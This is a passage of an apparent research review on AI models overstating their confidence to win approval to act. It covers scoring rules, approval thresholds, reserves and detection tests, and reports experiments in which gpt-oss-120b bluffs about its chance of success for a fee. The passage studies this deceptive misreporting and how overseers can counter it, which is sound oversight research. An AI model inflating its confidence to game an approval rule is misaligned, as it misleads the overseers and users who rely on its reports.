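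Suppose the chance of approval rises in a straight line from 0 at a report of 0.65 to 1 at a report of 0.85, a slope of 5. The Brier score's curvature is always 2, so a prize of 0.01 shifts the report by 0.01 × 5/2 = 0.025, and a model with p = 0.72 reports 0.745. The logarithmic score's curvature is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at p = 0.5 and about 101 at p = 0.99, so the same slope and prize would shift reports much less near certainty than near 0.5.

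The formula gives no shift where the approval rule is flat, but a large enough prize can still lead the model to report a value some distance from p. With the sharp threshold, for example, the rule is flat at p = 0.72, but the model still reports 0.75.

### Does the best approval rule create the distortion?

The overseer chooses the approval rule and so creates the extra payoff that leads the model to misreport. Lovén and Tarkoma argue that careful design can't prevent this, because the overseer's best rule always distorts the reports.

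The argument starts with rules under which the chance of approval is a straight-line function of the report, such as approving a report of r with probability r. With the Brier score and a prize of 0.01 for approval, the model adds 0.005 to nearly every report, and the overseer can subtract it. But this rule makes poor decisions. The overseer wants to approve every case above the break-even probability and none below it, yet the rule approves about 30% of cases with p = 0.3. A straight line that is zero below the break-even probability is zero everywhere, so it would approve nothing. The best rule therefore can't be a straight line, and the shift it causes varies from case to case.

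The claim depends on several conditions:

- There must be cases on both sides of the break-even probability. If every case were above it, the overseer could approve everything, and the model would have no reason to misreport.
- The approval prize must not exceed the penalty that a break-even model would pay for claiming certainty. Under the Brier score and a break-even probability of 0.4, this limit is (1 − 0.4)², or 0.36. Above it, no sharp threshold can separate the good cases from the bad ones.
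- The overseer controls only the approval rule. Someone else has fixed the score, and the overseer can't charge the model for permission to act.
- The model chooses the report with the highest expected payoff.

For overstatement to pay, the overseer must also be unable to recognize and punish inflated reports. A report of 75% from a model with p = 0.72 looks the same as a truthful report from a model with p = 0.75. The overseer can eventually detect the difference from outcomes, but the number of cases needed is inversely proportional to the square of the exaggeration, so detecting inflation of 1 percentage point takes about 100 times as many cases as detecting inflation of 10 points.

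Lovén and Tarkoma credit Boutilier with the result that such payoffs remove the incentive to report truthfully. They add that the overseer's best rule must itself be one of these payoffs. The overseer can still make good decisions by setting the threshold above the break-even probability, at what they call the reserve, to allow for inflated confidence.

### What an incentive means for a trained model

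A trained model can respond to an incentive without intending to mislead anyone. In reinforcement learning, a developer has the model attempt many cases and adjusts it to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. Suppose the model's reports on similar scans vary at random between 70% and 78%, and only those of at least 75% earn the reward for acting alone. Training will make the higher reports more common, even if the model never represents the threshold or plans to get past it.

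The incentive can also arise without the developer intending it. Arghal and colleagues point out that training on human feedback, which is standard practice, can produce manipulative or flattering behaviour that nobody designed. Lovén and Tarkoma suggest that if a learned reward model scores both accuracy and permission to act, the approval prize is the weight on permission relative to the weight on accuracy. The overseer may not know these weights, since they come from the model's training.

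Training that rewards high numbers may raise a model's reported confidence both at 40% and at 90%, but a reward for approval mainly raises reports that would otherwise fall just below the threshold. If the developer repeated the training with a threshold of 85% instead of 75%, the cluster of reports at 75% should move to 85%. Changing the threshold only after training is a weaker test, because a model that has learned to report 75% may keep doing so at a hospital with a different threshold.

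### Does a language model have a usable p or a stake in acting?

The formal models assume that the model knows p and gains something by acting, but a language model may do neither. In *Nudgeability* (2026), researchers inserted confident or doubtful wording into the reasoning of models that could either answer a problem or delegate it. Doubtful wording raised the delegation rate by a median of 20.6 percentage points across 18 combinations of model and task. But whether a model changed its behaviour on a problem had little to do with whether it could solve that problem unaided. At the median, 42% of the changes were well targeted, only 2 percentage points more than if the problems had been picked at random.

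This is evidence that a model's decision to delegate can depend more on wording than on competence. The model may still have an estimate of its competence, though perhaps a weak one. For instance, the token probabilities that Kumaran and colleagues measured in Gemma 3 27B separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance.

A model could gain by overstating its confidence even if it couldn't tell one case from another. Suppose it is right on 70% of all scans and has learned only this average. Under the Brier score alone, its best policy is to report 70% every time. With a threshold of 75% and an approval prize of 0.01, its best policy is to report 75% instead, because the extra penalty is only 0.0025. It would then keep every scan, although the hospital would prefer it to keep none.

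The doubt about the stake is harder to dismiss. A deployed model usually receives no reward for acting, so any stake has to come from its instructions or from a tendency left by training. If training never rewarded acting, there may be no approval prize. Arghal and colleagues dealt with the doubt about p by telling a language model its true chance of success. But they also put it in the role of an agent that earns a fee, so their experiment doesn't show whether models have such a stake without being given one.

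Better evidence would come from keeping the questions the same and changing what the model gains from its confidence reports. A researcher could ask for confidence with no threshold, then with thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%. If the model inflates its reports to reach the threshold, those that would have fallen just below should rise to meet it, and the model should inflate reports from further below when acting is worth more. If the reports stay the same, any overconfidence probably comes from honest error or from training that favours high numbers in general.

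## Can the rule be set so that overstating does not pay or does no harm?

In the earlier example, the overseer gains on average from letting a model act when its chance of success, p, is above 0.4, and the approval prize is 0.09. With the threshold at 0.4, the model reports 0.4 whenever p is between 0.1 and 0.4, and the overseer gets 0.135 per case instead of the possible 0.18. The overseer can recover the difference either by taking the prize away or by setting a higher threshold that allows for the exaggeration. (The figures below continue this example. Every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally common, β is 1, and the Brier score applies to every report unless the text says otherwise.)

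### Charging for approval

Boutilier's compensation rule pays the expert a strictly proper score minus whatever the resulting decision is worth to the expert. He proves that a payment makes truthful reporting the uniquely best policy only if it has this form. In the example, the overseer would charge the model 0.09 each time it acts. At p = 0.3, the charge would cancel the 0.09 prize for reporting 0.4, and the Brier penalty would rise by 0.01, so the model does better by reporting 0.3. The threshold can stay at 0.4, and both the approvals and the reports are then correct.

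The difficulty with human experts is getting them to take part, whereas a developer can require a forecast from a model. Suppose the weather forecaster from the earlier example gets $50 from a relative if the mayor moves the ceremony to the banquet hall. If the mayor deducts $50 whenever she chooses the hall, a forecaster who expects her to choose it anyway does better by giving no forecast and keeping the relative's money. The mayor can avoid this by paying $50 when she chooses the park and deducting nothing when she chooses the hall, plus a score for accuracy in either case. Boutilier therefore thinks compensation is worthwhile mainly when the expert's stake is small compared with the decision maker's, or when an employer can require a forecast.

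The charge also has to be the right size. If the overseer charges 0.08, a prize of 0.01 remains, and the model still inflates its reports when p is between 0.3 and 0.4. If the overseer charges 0.10, the model loses 0.01 by acting, so it reports just under 0.4 when p is between 0.4 and 0.5. Either mistake lowers the overseer's gain by 0.005 per case, or about 3%.

A developer who controls the training reward can achieve the same thing by not rewarding approval, but a hospital that buys a finished model cannot. Lovén and Tarkoma assume that the overseer is in the hospital's position, because an agent cannot be charged if it has no budget and someone else fixed its reward during training.

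### Ignoring or hiding the threshold

Without a charge, only an approval rule that ignores the report keeps reports truthful, and such a rule screens out no one.

Boutilier points out that keeping the threshold secret reduces what an expert can gain from a misreport but doesn't eliminate it. If the model treats all thresholds between 0 and 1 as equally likely, every extra point of confidence improves its chance of approval by the same amount, and its best report is p + 0.045. With the real threshold at 0.4, the overseer would wrongly approve only the cases with p between 0.355 and 0.4. But training would probably reveal the threshold, because the model makes thousands of reports and gets a reward for some of them.

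Chan suggests a flat payment combined with audits that are more likely to catch larger misreports. This restores truthful reporting when the expert's prediction influences the event, but he admits that it is unclear how to penalize an algorithm for failing an audit. The audits also wouldn't remove an approval prize. If the expected audit penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, it works like the Brier penalty and the same inflation band appears.

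### Randomising the decision

In the earlier example of the two treatments, the model steered the hospital towards the worse one because the hospital could score only the prediction for the treatment it gave. The solution is to give every option some chance of selection and to divide each penalty by that chance. Suppose the hospital gives the treatment with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. If S is the expected Brier penalty for the favoured treatment and S′ is the one for the other, the model's total expected penalty is

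0.9 × S/0.9 + 0.1 × S′/0.1 = S + S′.

The probabilities cancel, so the model can't gain by influencing the choice. Truthful reports of 0.6 and 0.1 now have an expected penalty of 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33. Reporting 0 for the better treatment raises it to 0.60 + 0.09 = 0.69. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) uses the same weighting for any number of options.

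Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, prove that strict incentives for accuracy require every option to have a positive probability of being chosen. If the hospital would never give a treatment after a certain report, the model could predict anything about that treatment in that report without consequence.

The drawback is that the decision maker must sometimes choose the option it believes is worse. It can do so as rarely as 1% of the time, but it must then multiply the penalties in those cases by 100, which makes them erratic and gives a model in training a very noisy reward. The decision maker also has to follow through on the random choice, and a hospital could hardly give a patient the treatment it believes is worse in order to encourage honest forecasts.

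Some overseers can avoid randomising. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists several alternatives, including scoring a proxy for the outcome. For example, an overseer who rejects a coding agent's change could still run it in a test environment and score the agent's confidence against the result. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes having several experts compete for a fixed total score, so an expert can gain only if another loses. An expert then gains nothing by steering the decision towards an easily predicted option, because its rivals would predict that option just as well.

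Randomising does not remove the prize a model gets for approval. Chen and colleagues assume that the experts don't care which option the decision maker picks, but a model that gains from approval does care. If an overseer approves a random 5% of the reports below a threshold, reaching the threshold still raises the chance of approval from 5% to 100%. That increase is worth 0.0855 to the model, compared with 0.09 without randomising, so the inflation band hardly narrows.

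### Paying in shares

An overseer who wants only a good recommendation doesn't need to randomise. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* studies an expert who recommends an action and predicts its result, and a decision maker who always follows the recommendation. Paying the expert for accuracy can lead them to recommend a worse action. Suppose the best action could lead to any of ten outcomes with equal probability, while a worse action is certain to lead to one bad outcome. Under a version of the Brier score in which higher is better, an honest forecast earns 0.1 on average for the best action and 1 for the worse action, so the expert recommends the worse one.

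"Decision Scoring Rules" proves that any payment that encourages an expert to recommend the best action must amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the decision maker's project. Such payments can also strictly reward honesty about the expected value of the recommended action, but not about anything else, such as how much its results vary.

In the running example, a share would pay what the overseer gains, which is 0.6 if an action succeeds and −0.4 if it fails. Suppose the price starts at zero and rises steadily as the model buys, reaching 0.3 at 0.3 of a share. At p = 0.7, a share is worth 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.3 on average, so the model buys 0.3 of a share, paying 0.045 for something worth 0.09 on average. The overseer can infer from the purchase that p is 0.7. If p is below 0.4, a share has a negative expected value, so the model recommends deferring and buys none. The overseer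 then learns only that p is below 0.4.

A separate prize for acting also distorts this scheme, but less than it distorts the Brier score. If the model holds one share and acting is worth an extra 0.09 to it, it recommends acting whenever p − 0.4 + 0.09 is positive, which means whenever p is above 0.31. With ten shares, the cut-off rises to 0.391. Making the Brier score ten times as heavy narrows its inflation band only from 0.3 to about 0.095, because the Brier penalty for a small exaggeration is so small. A stake in the results therefore keeps bad cases out more effectively than a heavier penalty for inaccuracy.

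### Raising the threshold to the reserve

If the overseer can change neither the score nor the prize, it can still change the threshold. The reserve is the threshold at which inflating costs a model with break-even probability exactly what approval is worth. Under the Brier score, a threshold of r₀ satisfies this when

(r₀ − 0.4)² = 0.09,

so r₀ is 0.7.

| p | Penalty for reporting 0.7 | Report | Allowed to act? | Overseer's expected gain |
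|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3025 | 0.15 | no | 0 |
| 0.39 | 0.0961 | 0.39 | no | 0 |
| 0.41 | 0.0841 | 0.70 | yes | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.0400 | 0.70 | yes | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | – | 0.90 | yes | 0.50 |

When the model's confidence is below 0.4, the penalty for reporting 0.7 exceeds the prize, so the model reports truthfully and defers. From 0.4 to 0.7, it reports 0.7 and acts. The overseer approves exactly the right cases and gets the full 0.18 per case.

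The reports are no more accurate than under the naive threshold. The model still inflates 30% of them, now to 0.7, and succeeds in only 55% of those cases. But it now exaggerates on cases that the overseer wants it to handle anyway.

Lovén and Tarkoma prove that a reserve works for every strictly proper score, provided that the prize isn't too large. Its position depends on the score. Under the logarithmic score, with the same break-even probability and a prize of 0.09, the reserve is about 0.61. It doesn't depend on how common good and bad cases are, because it comes from the calculation of a single break-even model. (In an auction, by contrast, the best reserve price depends on how the bidders' valuations are distributed.)

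### If the overseer misjudges the prize

The overseer needs to know γ/β, which comes from the model's training. The table shows what happens if the overseer sets the threshold at 0.7 but the prize isn't 0.09.

| Actual prize | Model acts when p is above | Overseer's loss per case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.045 |
| 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| 0.09 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.16 | 0.3 | 0.005 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.020 |

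A rough estimate is good enough in the middle of the table, but the first row is more worrying. If the model has no stake in acting and reports truthfully, a threshold of 0.7 loses as much as the naive threshold does with a model that inflates its confidence. The same happens if the overseer raises the threshold from 0.4 to 0.7 after training and the model keeps reporting as before. An overseer should therefore have evidence of inflation before using a reserve.

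In theory, the overseer could work out the size of the prize from the models' reports. With a threshold of 0.7 and a prize of 0.09, a model reports truthfully when its confidence is below 0.4 and reports 0.7 when its confidence is between 0.4 and 0.7, which leaves a gap in the reports between those two values. The width of the gap is the square root of the prize, whatever the mix of cases. A real model's reports would be noisier, and stating confidence in round numbers also leaves gaps, so the overseer would have to check that the gap moves with the threshold.

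The calculation also treats each case as the only one. If the overseer can withdraw permission from a model whose reports are repeatedly too high, the model gains less from being allowed to act on one more case, so the reserve should be lower.

### A gradual rule

Lovén and Tarkoma think no real approval process could switch from rejecting everything to approving everything at a single report. The example doesn't need such a switch, because the chance of approval can rise in a straight line from 0 at a report of 0.55 to 1 at a report of 0.7. Each extra percentage point of reported confidence then raises that chance by about 6.7 percentage points, which is worth 0.006 to the model.

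On this slope, the model gains by raising its report until it exaggerates by 0.3, where the Brier penalty for one more point also reaches 0.006. If p is above 0.4, the report reaches 0.7 before the exaggeration reaches 0.3, so the model reports at least 0.7 and always acts. If p is 0.35, the best report on the slope is 0.65. That report gives a two-thirds chance of approval, worth 0.06, but carries a penalty of 0.09, so the model does better by reporting 0.35. The gradual rule thus leads to the same reports and approvals as the sharp threshold.

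No gentler slope can do this. Suppose the chance of approval starts rising at 0.45 instead of 0.55. The model then exaggerates by at most 0.18:

| p | Report | Chance of approval | Chance the overseer wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.38 | 0.56 | 44% | 0% |
| 0.42 | 0.60 | 60% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 0.68 | 92% | 100% |
| 0.55 | 0.70 | 100% | 100% |

The overseer sometimes approves cases with p between 0.36 and 0.4 and sometimes rejects cases with p between 0.4 and 0.52. These mistakes lose about 0.0015 per case, less than 1% of the possible gain, because they occur where the overseer has little to gain or lose. Lovén and Tarkoma show that when the slope falls just short of the critical slope, the loss under the best rule for that slope grows with the cube of the shortfall, so halving the shortfall cuts the loss to about an eighth.

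The rule needs a corner at 0.7. If the chance of approval levelled off smoothly, the last small increase in the report would gain almost nothing, and some models with p above 0.4 would not raise their reports enough to get full approval.

### When no threshold works

If the prize is above 0.36, the limit given earlier, some models with p below 0.4 will report 100%, and no threshold can exclude them without also excluding good cases. But the overseer can reduce the expected prize by approving only some of the reports of 100%. If the prize is 0.5, approving a random 72% of them reduces the expected prize to 0.72 × 0.5 = 0.36, which equals the expected score that a model with p = 0.4 loses by overstating. Models with p above 0.4 then report 100%, while those with p below 0.4 report truthfully and defer.

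Lovén and Tarkoma prove that this is the best rule among those that keep out all cases below the break-even probability. But an overseer may not want to be so strict. The strict rule approves 72% of the good cases and gives 0.130 per case. Approving every report of 100% also lets in the cases with p between 0.29 and 0.4, but gives 0.174, almost the full 0.18. The strict rule makes sense if a bad approval is unacceptable in itself, for example because it breaks a legal limit.

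A developer who can change the training has better options. Weighting the Brier score four times as heavily reduces a prize of 0.5 to 0.125, and a reserve then exists at about 0.75. Under the logarithmic score, a reserve always exists, because a model that claims certainty while having any doubt has an infinite expected penalty. In practice, a developer would have to cap that penalty, which again limits how large the prize can be for a reserve to exist.

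### When there is no outcome to score

The reserve works only if the Brier penalty also applies to deferred cases. Otherwise, as in the earlier coding agent example, the model can avoid the penalty by not acting. With a prize of 0.09 and a threshold of 0.7, acting is then worthwhile for the model only when p is at least 0.9. The overseer gets 0.055 per case, less than it would get by approving everything.

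The overseer could obtain the missing outcomes by approving a random 5% of the reports below the threshold. Multiplying the penalty by 20 in those cases restores the full expected penalty for every report. Since a low report now has a 5% chance of approval, the reserve drops slightly, from 0.7 to about 0.69. Randomly approving bad cases loses 0.004 per case on average. That loss is small in this example, but a single bad approval might be unacceptable if the model controls something dangerous.

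### Who else uses the number?

Lovén and Tarkoma distinguish uses in which only the approval matters from uses in which someone also relies on the reported number. If an overseer uses a coding agent's confidence only to decide whether the agent may proceed, and then discards it, the reserve is enough, and rewarding truthful reports as well would not improve any decision.

Overstating can do harm if a model's confidence goes into a patient's record, because a doctor who reads "70%" can't tell whether p was 0.42 or 0.68. Someone who knows that the hospital uses a reserve can replace 70% with the average success rate of those cases, 55%, but can't recover the differences between them. Lovén and Tarkoma also point out that averaging the forecasts of several inflating models doesn't cancel out the inflation, and that an insurer that bases a premium on the number will charge too much or too little.

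These uses need a report that brings the model no extra reward, which a charge for approval would provide. The hospital could also ask for a second number after the decision and apply the Brier score to it separately. The model would then do best by reporting p as the second number, as long as nothing else depended on it. If the hospital used that number for later decisions, the model would have a reason to inflate it too.

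### When applicants manipulate the evidence

Research on strategic classification deals with a related problem, in which the people being classified manipulate the classifier's inputs and the classifier itself misreports nothing. For example, a job seeker may exaggerate on a CV, or a criminal may disguise malware. In *When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025), the decision maker first announces when the classifier will accept, reject or abstain. Applicants then decide whether to alter their observable features at some expense, though doing so doesn't change whether they are qualified.

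In the paper's main example, applicants have true scores between −2 and 2, with all scores equally common, and everyone above 0 is qualified. The classifier accepts visible scores above 0 and rejects those below. If nobody manipulates their score, it makes no errors and never needs to abstain. If acceptance is worth enough for applicants to raise their visible scores by up to 1 point, unqualified applicants with true scores between −1 and 0 can get accepted, and the classifier is then wrong about a quarter of all applicants.

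The decision maker can respond by abstaining on every visible score between −1 and 1. Qualified applicants with scores between 0 and 1 raise them to 1 and get accepted. Unqualified applicants can't raise theirs that far, so they don't manipulate, and those between −1 and 0 go to manual review. If a review counts as 0.2 of an error, the total loss falls from 0.25 to 0.05 per applicant. More generally, Alkarmi and colleagues find that a decision maker who expects manipulation should abstain at least as much as one who doesn't, if the classifier ranks applicants sensibly.

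As with the reserve, the decision maker raises the bar by the most that a borderline applicant would exaggerate, and qualified applicants just below the new bar exaggerate to reach it. No bar works if applicants can raise their scores by more than 4 points, the whole width of the scale, because then everyone can get accepted.

In this example, though, abstention helps only because the cut-off is badly placed and Alkarmi and colleagues hold the classifier fixed. If the decision maker could move the acceptance cut-off from 0 to 1 and reject everyone below it, the same qualified applicants would raise their scores to 1, no unqualified applicant would get in, and nobody would need a manual review.

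## Do models overstate confidence when the report decides who gets the task?

Before raising the threshold to the reserve, a hospital needs evidence that the model inflates its confidence. To get it, the hospital has to test whether the model's confidence reports change when they decide who reads each scan. Counting errors among the scans the model keeps can't provide that evidence, because honest misjudgement and noisy scores can also make a model look overconfident on those scans.

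### How to tell inflation from overconfidence

The most direct test, suggested earlier, is to ask a model for its confidence on the same questions, first without stakes and then with a threshold set at different levels. The invented figures below are for a model that answers 600 questions and raises its reported confidence whenever it would otherwise fall short of the threshold by up to 10 points.

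| Reported confidence | No threshold | Threshold of 73% | Threshold of 83% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58–62% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 63–67% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 68–72% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 73–77% | 100 | 300 | 0 |
| 78–82% | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 83–87% | 100 | 100 | 300 |

The gap and the pile-up both move with the threshold. A threshold of 73% works better than 75%, because a model that tends to report round numbers might often report 75% regardless of the threshold. Mentioning 73% in the prompt could also draw reports towards it, so the version without stakes should mention the same number but attach no consequence to it.

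Real reports would be messier, so a researcher would need a density test, which checks whether the number of reports jumps at the threshold. The simplest version compares the counts just above and just below it. If 200 reports fall within five points of the threshold and each is equally likely to land on either side, about 100 should land above, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 140 would be almost six standard deviations too high. If high reports are more common than low ones in general, the researcher can fit a smooth curve to the counts on each side and check whether the curves meet at the threshold.

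Confidence reports bunch at the threshold only when the penalty grows with the size of the exaggeration. If nothing penalizes the report, the model loses nothing by reporting 100%, so its reports will not bunch there.

Another check is to measure accuracy just above the threshold. With the threshold at 73%, the model in the table reports exactly 73% on 220 questions and is right on about 68% of them, while its reports of 78% and above are accurate. But this check takes a lot of data. The standard error of an accuracy rate shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so detecting a gap half as wide takes four times as many answers. A researcher would need about 315 reports of 73% for the 5-point gap to equal two standard errors. If the model raised reports by at most 5 points instead of 10, the gap would be 2.5 points and the researcher would need about 1,260. The model would also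 report 73% less often, so the experiment would need roughly seven times as many questions.

None of these tests can distinguish honest error from the effect of training that favours high reported confidence, because neither changes with the threshold. The tests can also miss inflation the model learned in training at a different threshold.

### The Confidence Game

In the inflation band described earlier, the Brier penalty limits how far a model exaggerates. Arghal and colleagues study an agent whose reports nobody scores, so only its reputation restrains it. In the one-round version of their game, a strategic agent always reports high confidence. Their main results are for the two-round version.

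In each round, a user has a task that is worth 1 to her if it succeeds. She can do it herself, which always works but takes effort she values at 0.5, or delegate it to an agent for a fee of 0.1. (These values are from the paper's experiment.) Delegating is worth the chance of success minus 0.1, so she should delegate when that chance is above 60%. The agent knows whether the task is easy for it, with an 85% chance of success, or hard, with a 15% chance, and it reports one of these two numbers.

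The user doesn't know whether the agent is able or less able, or whether it is honest or strategic. If it is able, 80% of its tasks are easy, compared with 20% if it is less able. An honest agent reports the true number, and a strategic one reports whatever earns it the most in fees over the two rounds. The user starts with a probability for each attribute and updates both from what she sees. She sees whether a task succeeded only if she delegated it.

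### Why honest reporting unravels

Recall that a user who believed every report would put a failure after a high report down to bad luck. The outcome would then tell her nothing about the agent's honesty or ability, and only the report itself would affect the agent's future. A high report would also help that future, because it would suggest that the agent gets many easy tasks. A strategic agent with a hard task would therefore gain the fee now and lose nothing later by reporting 85%. So truthful reporting can't be an equilibrium, meaning a situation in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour. (For the first round, the proof leaves out equilibria whose final round could be better for both sides.)

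### When the user forgives a failure

Once the user expects the agent to bluff by reporting high confidence on hard tasks, a failure counts against it. Whether she delegates again depends on how much she trusted the agent before the failure. The table applies the paper's formulas to a user who thinks the agent is equally likely to be able or less able, and who expects strategic agents to report 85% every time.

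| Initial belief that the agent is honest | Expected success after a high report, round one | Expected success after a high report, round two, if the first task failed | Delegates again after a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 56% | – | never delegates |
| 50% | 62% | 45% | no |
| 70% | 69% | 50% | no |
| 90% | 79% | 62% | yes |

At 90%, the agent's reputation survives a failure, so a strategic agent does best by bluffing on every hard task, no matter how much it values the second round.

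At 70%, the agent has to weigh this round's fee against the next one. Suppose it gives the first round a weight of 0.65 and the second 0.35. Bluffing earns the first fee and leaves a 15% chance that the task succeeds, in which case the agent keeps the user's trust and earns the second fee too. In units of one fee, this is worth 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.15, or about 0.70. A truthful report of 15% loses the first fee but secures the second, because only honest agents are expected to report hard tasks truthfully. That is worth 0.35, so the agent bluffs. If the first round's weight is 0.25 instead, bluffing is worth 0.36 and the truthful report 0.75, so the agent tells the truth. Bluffing is the better choice when the first round's weight is above about 0.46.

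Below that weight, the equilibrium is for the agent to bluff on some hard tasks, just often enough that a failure leaves the user undecided about whether to forgive it. The agent can't bluff on every hard task, but if it never bluffed, the user would go back to forgiving every failure, which would give the agent a reason to bluff again. If the user initially believes there is a 70% chance that the agent is honest, and the weight is 0.25, the formulas give a bluff on 33% of hard tasks and forgiveness for 61% of failures. A more patient agent doesn't bluff less, because the user responds by forgiving more often.

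Also, in a narrow range of beliefs, even a successful task can't preserve an agent's reputation if strategic agents always bluff. In that range, an agent always bluffs only if this round's fee is worth more to it than the next one.

### When an agent understates its confidence

Reporting 15% on an easy task makes sense only if the user considers a low report at least as good a sign as a high one. Honest agents report high only on easy tasks, so strategic agents can make a low report the better sign only if they outnumber honest ones. If the user thinks 30% of agents are honest, strategic agents must report high on hard tasks at least 43 percentage points more often than on easy ones. So strategic agents understate on easy tasks only if they also bluff on some hard ones. This minimum difference depends only on the share of honest agents, so changing the fee doesn't affect it.

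### What if miscalibration itself is costly?

In the Confidence Game, bluffing hurts an agent only when the user draws conclusions from a failure. *Costly miscalibration* (Guo and Shmaya, 2021) instead studies a platform that incurs a direct penalty when its forecasts don't match the truth. If the penalty is small, the platform makes more extreme forecasts and the customer responds less to them. If the penalty is large, the platform can do as well as it would by publicly committing to a forecasting rule in advance.

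That rule need not be very informative. *Costly Miscalibration in Communication* (Guo and Shmaya, 2018), an earlier version of the work, applies the cost when a message's stated probability differs from the true probability given that message. A forecast can avoid this cost by grouping bad cases with good ones. With 50 easy and 50 hard tasks at the success rates above, the platform could report 60% for all the easy tasks and 27 of the hard ones, and 15% for the rest. Both numbers would be about right on average, so the miscalibration cost would be close to zero. But the customer would delegate 77 tasks instead of 50 and end up hardly better off than if she had done everything herself.

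The Brier score would penalize this mixing, because its expected penalty grows as a report moves away from the agent's own probability for that task. A report of 60% would add an expected 0.0625 to the penalty on an easy task and 0.2025 on a hard one. A penalty for miscalibration alone would still let the agent hide which tasks are hard.

In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024), the user tests whether all the past forecasts, taken together, are calibrated. She follows the current forecast if they are and otherwise ignores it, which leaves the forecaster worse off. An informed forecaster can always pass this test in the long run by telling the truth, but it may prefer to fail if being ignored does it little harm.

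### A language model as the agent

Arghal and colleagues put gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, in the agent's position. In the prompt, they gave the model its true chance of success, 85% or 15%, so it didn't have to estimate this. They also told the model that it was strategic and able, that it would receive 0.10 whenever the user delegated, and that a strategic agent's report didn't have to match the truth. In each round, the model wrote down the payoff it expected from each possible report and then chose which report to give.

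The researchers varied the user's belief in the agent's honesty (five levels), the user's belief in its ability (five levels) and the weight on the first round (four levels), which gave 100 states. In each state, they asked the model about an easy task 20 times and a hard task 20 times. The model reported high confidence on 98.3% of easy tasks and 56.0% of hard ones. In 75 of the 100 states, it overstated its confidence on at least half of the hard tasks.

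Since the model had its true probability in front of it, honest error can't explain these reports. Whether the fee explains them is less clear. If it does, the bluffing rate should rise when the first fee matters more:

| If strategic agents always bluff, the user | Weight 0.05 | Weight 0.25 | Weight 0.45 | Weight 0.65 | Rate in theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delegates, and forgives a failure | 55% | 64% | 58% | 75% | 100% at every weight |
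| delegates, but not after a failure | 57% | 59% | 53% | 69% | 57% on average up to 0.45, then 100% |
| never delegates | 38% | 50% | 46% | 53% | no prediction |

The jump at 0.65 in the second row matches the theory's prediction and is the best evidence here that the model responds to the payoffs. But the same jump appears in the first row, where the agent loses nothing by failing. The model's stated payoffs help to explain this. In those states, it expected to earn only 44% of the fee in the next round after a bluff, although the user would have been certain to delegate. It also estimated, on average, a 68% chance that she would act on a high report in the first round, in states where she always would. Its choices were sensible given these estimates, since it chose the better report 95% of the time when the two had different stated payoffs.

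In the third row, the model still bluffed on 47% of hard tasks, but this is harder to attribute to the fee. A user who knew the model's actual bluffing rate would delegate after a high report in half of these states, so some of the bluffs could have earned the fee. In the other half, a high report earned nothing in that round.

The wording of the request also changed the bluffing rate a great deal, on the same 100 states:

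| What the prompt asked for | High reports on hard tasks |
|---|---|
| A report, with no description of how the user decides | 86% |
| A report, with the user described as rational | 83% |
| A report and a guess at how the user will respond | 71% |
| A report after thinking through both rounds | 62% |
| A report after stating the payoffs in both rounds | 56% |

The main experiment, in the last row, had the lowest of the five rates, 56%. A sixth prompt gave little more than the payoffs, the user's beliefs and the true probability. With this prompt, the model often took a dishonest agent to be one that reports the opposite of the truth, and it understated its confidence on easy tasks. The researchers attributed this to the missing description of the user and did not calculate a rate for this prompt. But the result also suggests that the model was partly acting out the role the prompt had given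 it, as a person might bluff when asked to play a strategic seller in a game.

The experiment shows that gpt-oss-120b will overstate its confidence when the prompt includes a fee and a role that allows overstatement. It is much weaker evidence about a deployed model that has neither. Running the same prompts with only the fee, and then with only the word "strategic", would help separate their effects.

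### The same model on real questions

In a second experiment, the model had to judge its own chance of being right on mathematics questions from SuperGPQA, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. The researchers asked each question once plainly and once inside the game, where the model could report any confidence from 0 to 1. The results cover 1,088 pairs of answers to 478 questions.

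| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Accuracy | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Average confidence when right minus when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Accuracy when confidence is 0.90 or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The gap between stated confidence and accuracy doubled, but only about a third of the increase came from higher stated confidence, which rose by 3.5 percentage points (95% interval 1.5 to 5.6). The rest came from accuracy, which fell by 6.1 points. Inflation as defined here can explain only the rise in confidence. The researchers couldn't find out why accuracy fell. It stayed lower when they shortened the game prompt, lifted the limit on answer length or removed the instruction to reason about the game.

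The fourth row may matter more to a user than the third. The reports also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, which is harder to correct than a constant exaggeration that a user could subtract. A user who raised her threshold to 0.90 would still accept wrong answers 26% of the time in the game, compared with 13% when the model answered plainly.

Confidence rose by 3.5 points on average, but the changes were larger among the doubtful answers. In 200 of the pairs, the model's plain confidence was below 0.6, the level at which delegation becomes worthwhile. Inside the game, it reported at least 0.6 on 65% of these. Part of this rise is probably due to chance rather than the fee, because the model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, and a group chosen for its low first reports would tend to have higher second ones anyway. Asking the plain question twice would show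 how large that part is.

The reports didn't bunch at 0.6 in a way that a density test could use. In the game, 94% of them were multiples of 0.1, compared with 10% of the plain reports, and 56% were exactly 1.0. The large share at 1.0 fits a game in which nothing penalizes extra confidence. But because nearly all the reports were multiples of 0.1, a pile-up at 0.6 could simply reflect rounding.

### What inflation costs the user

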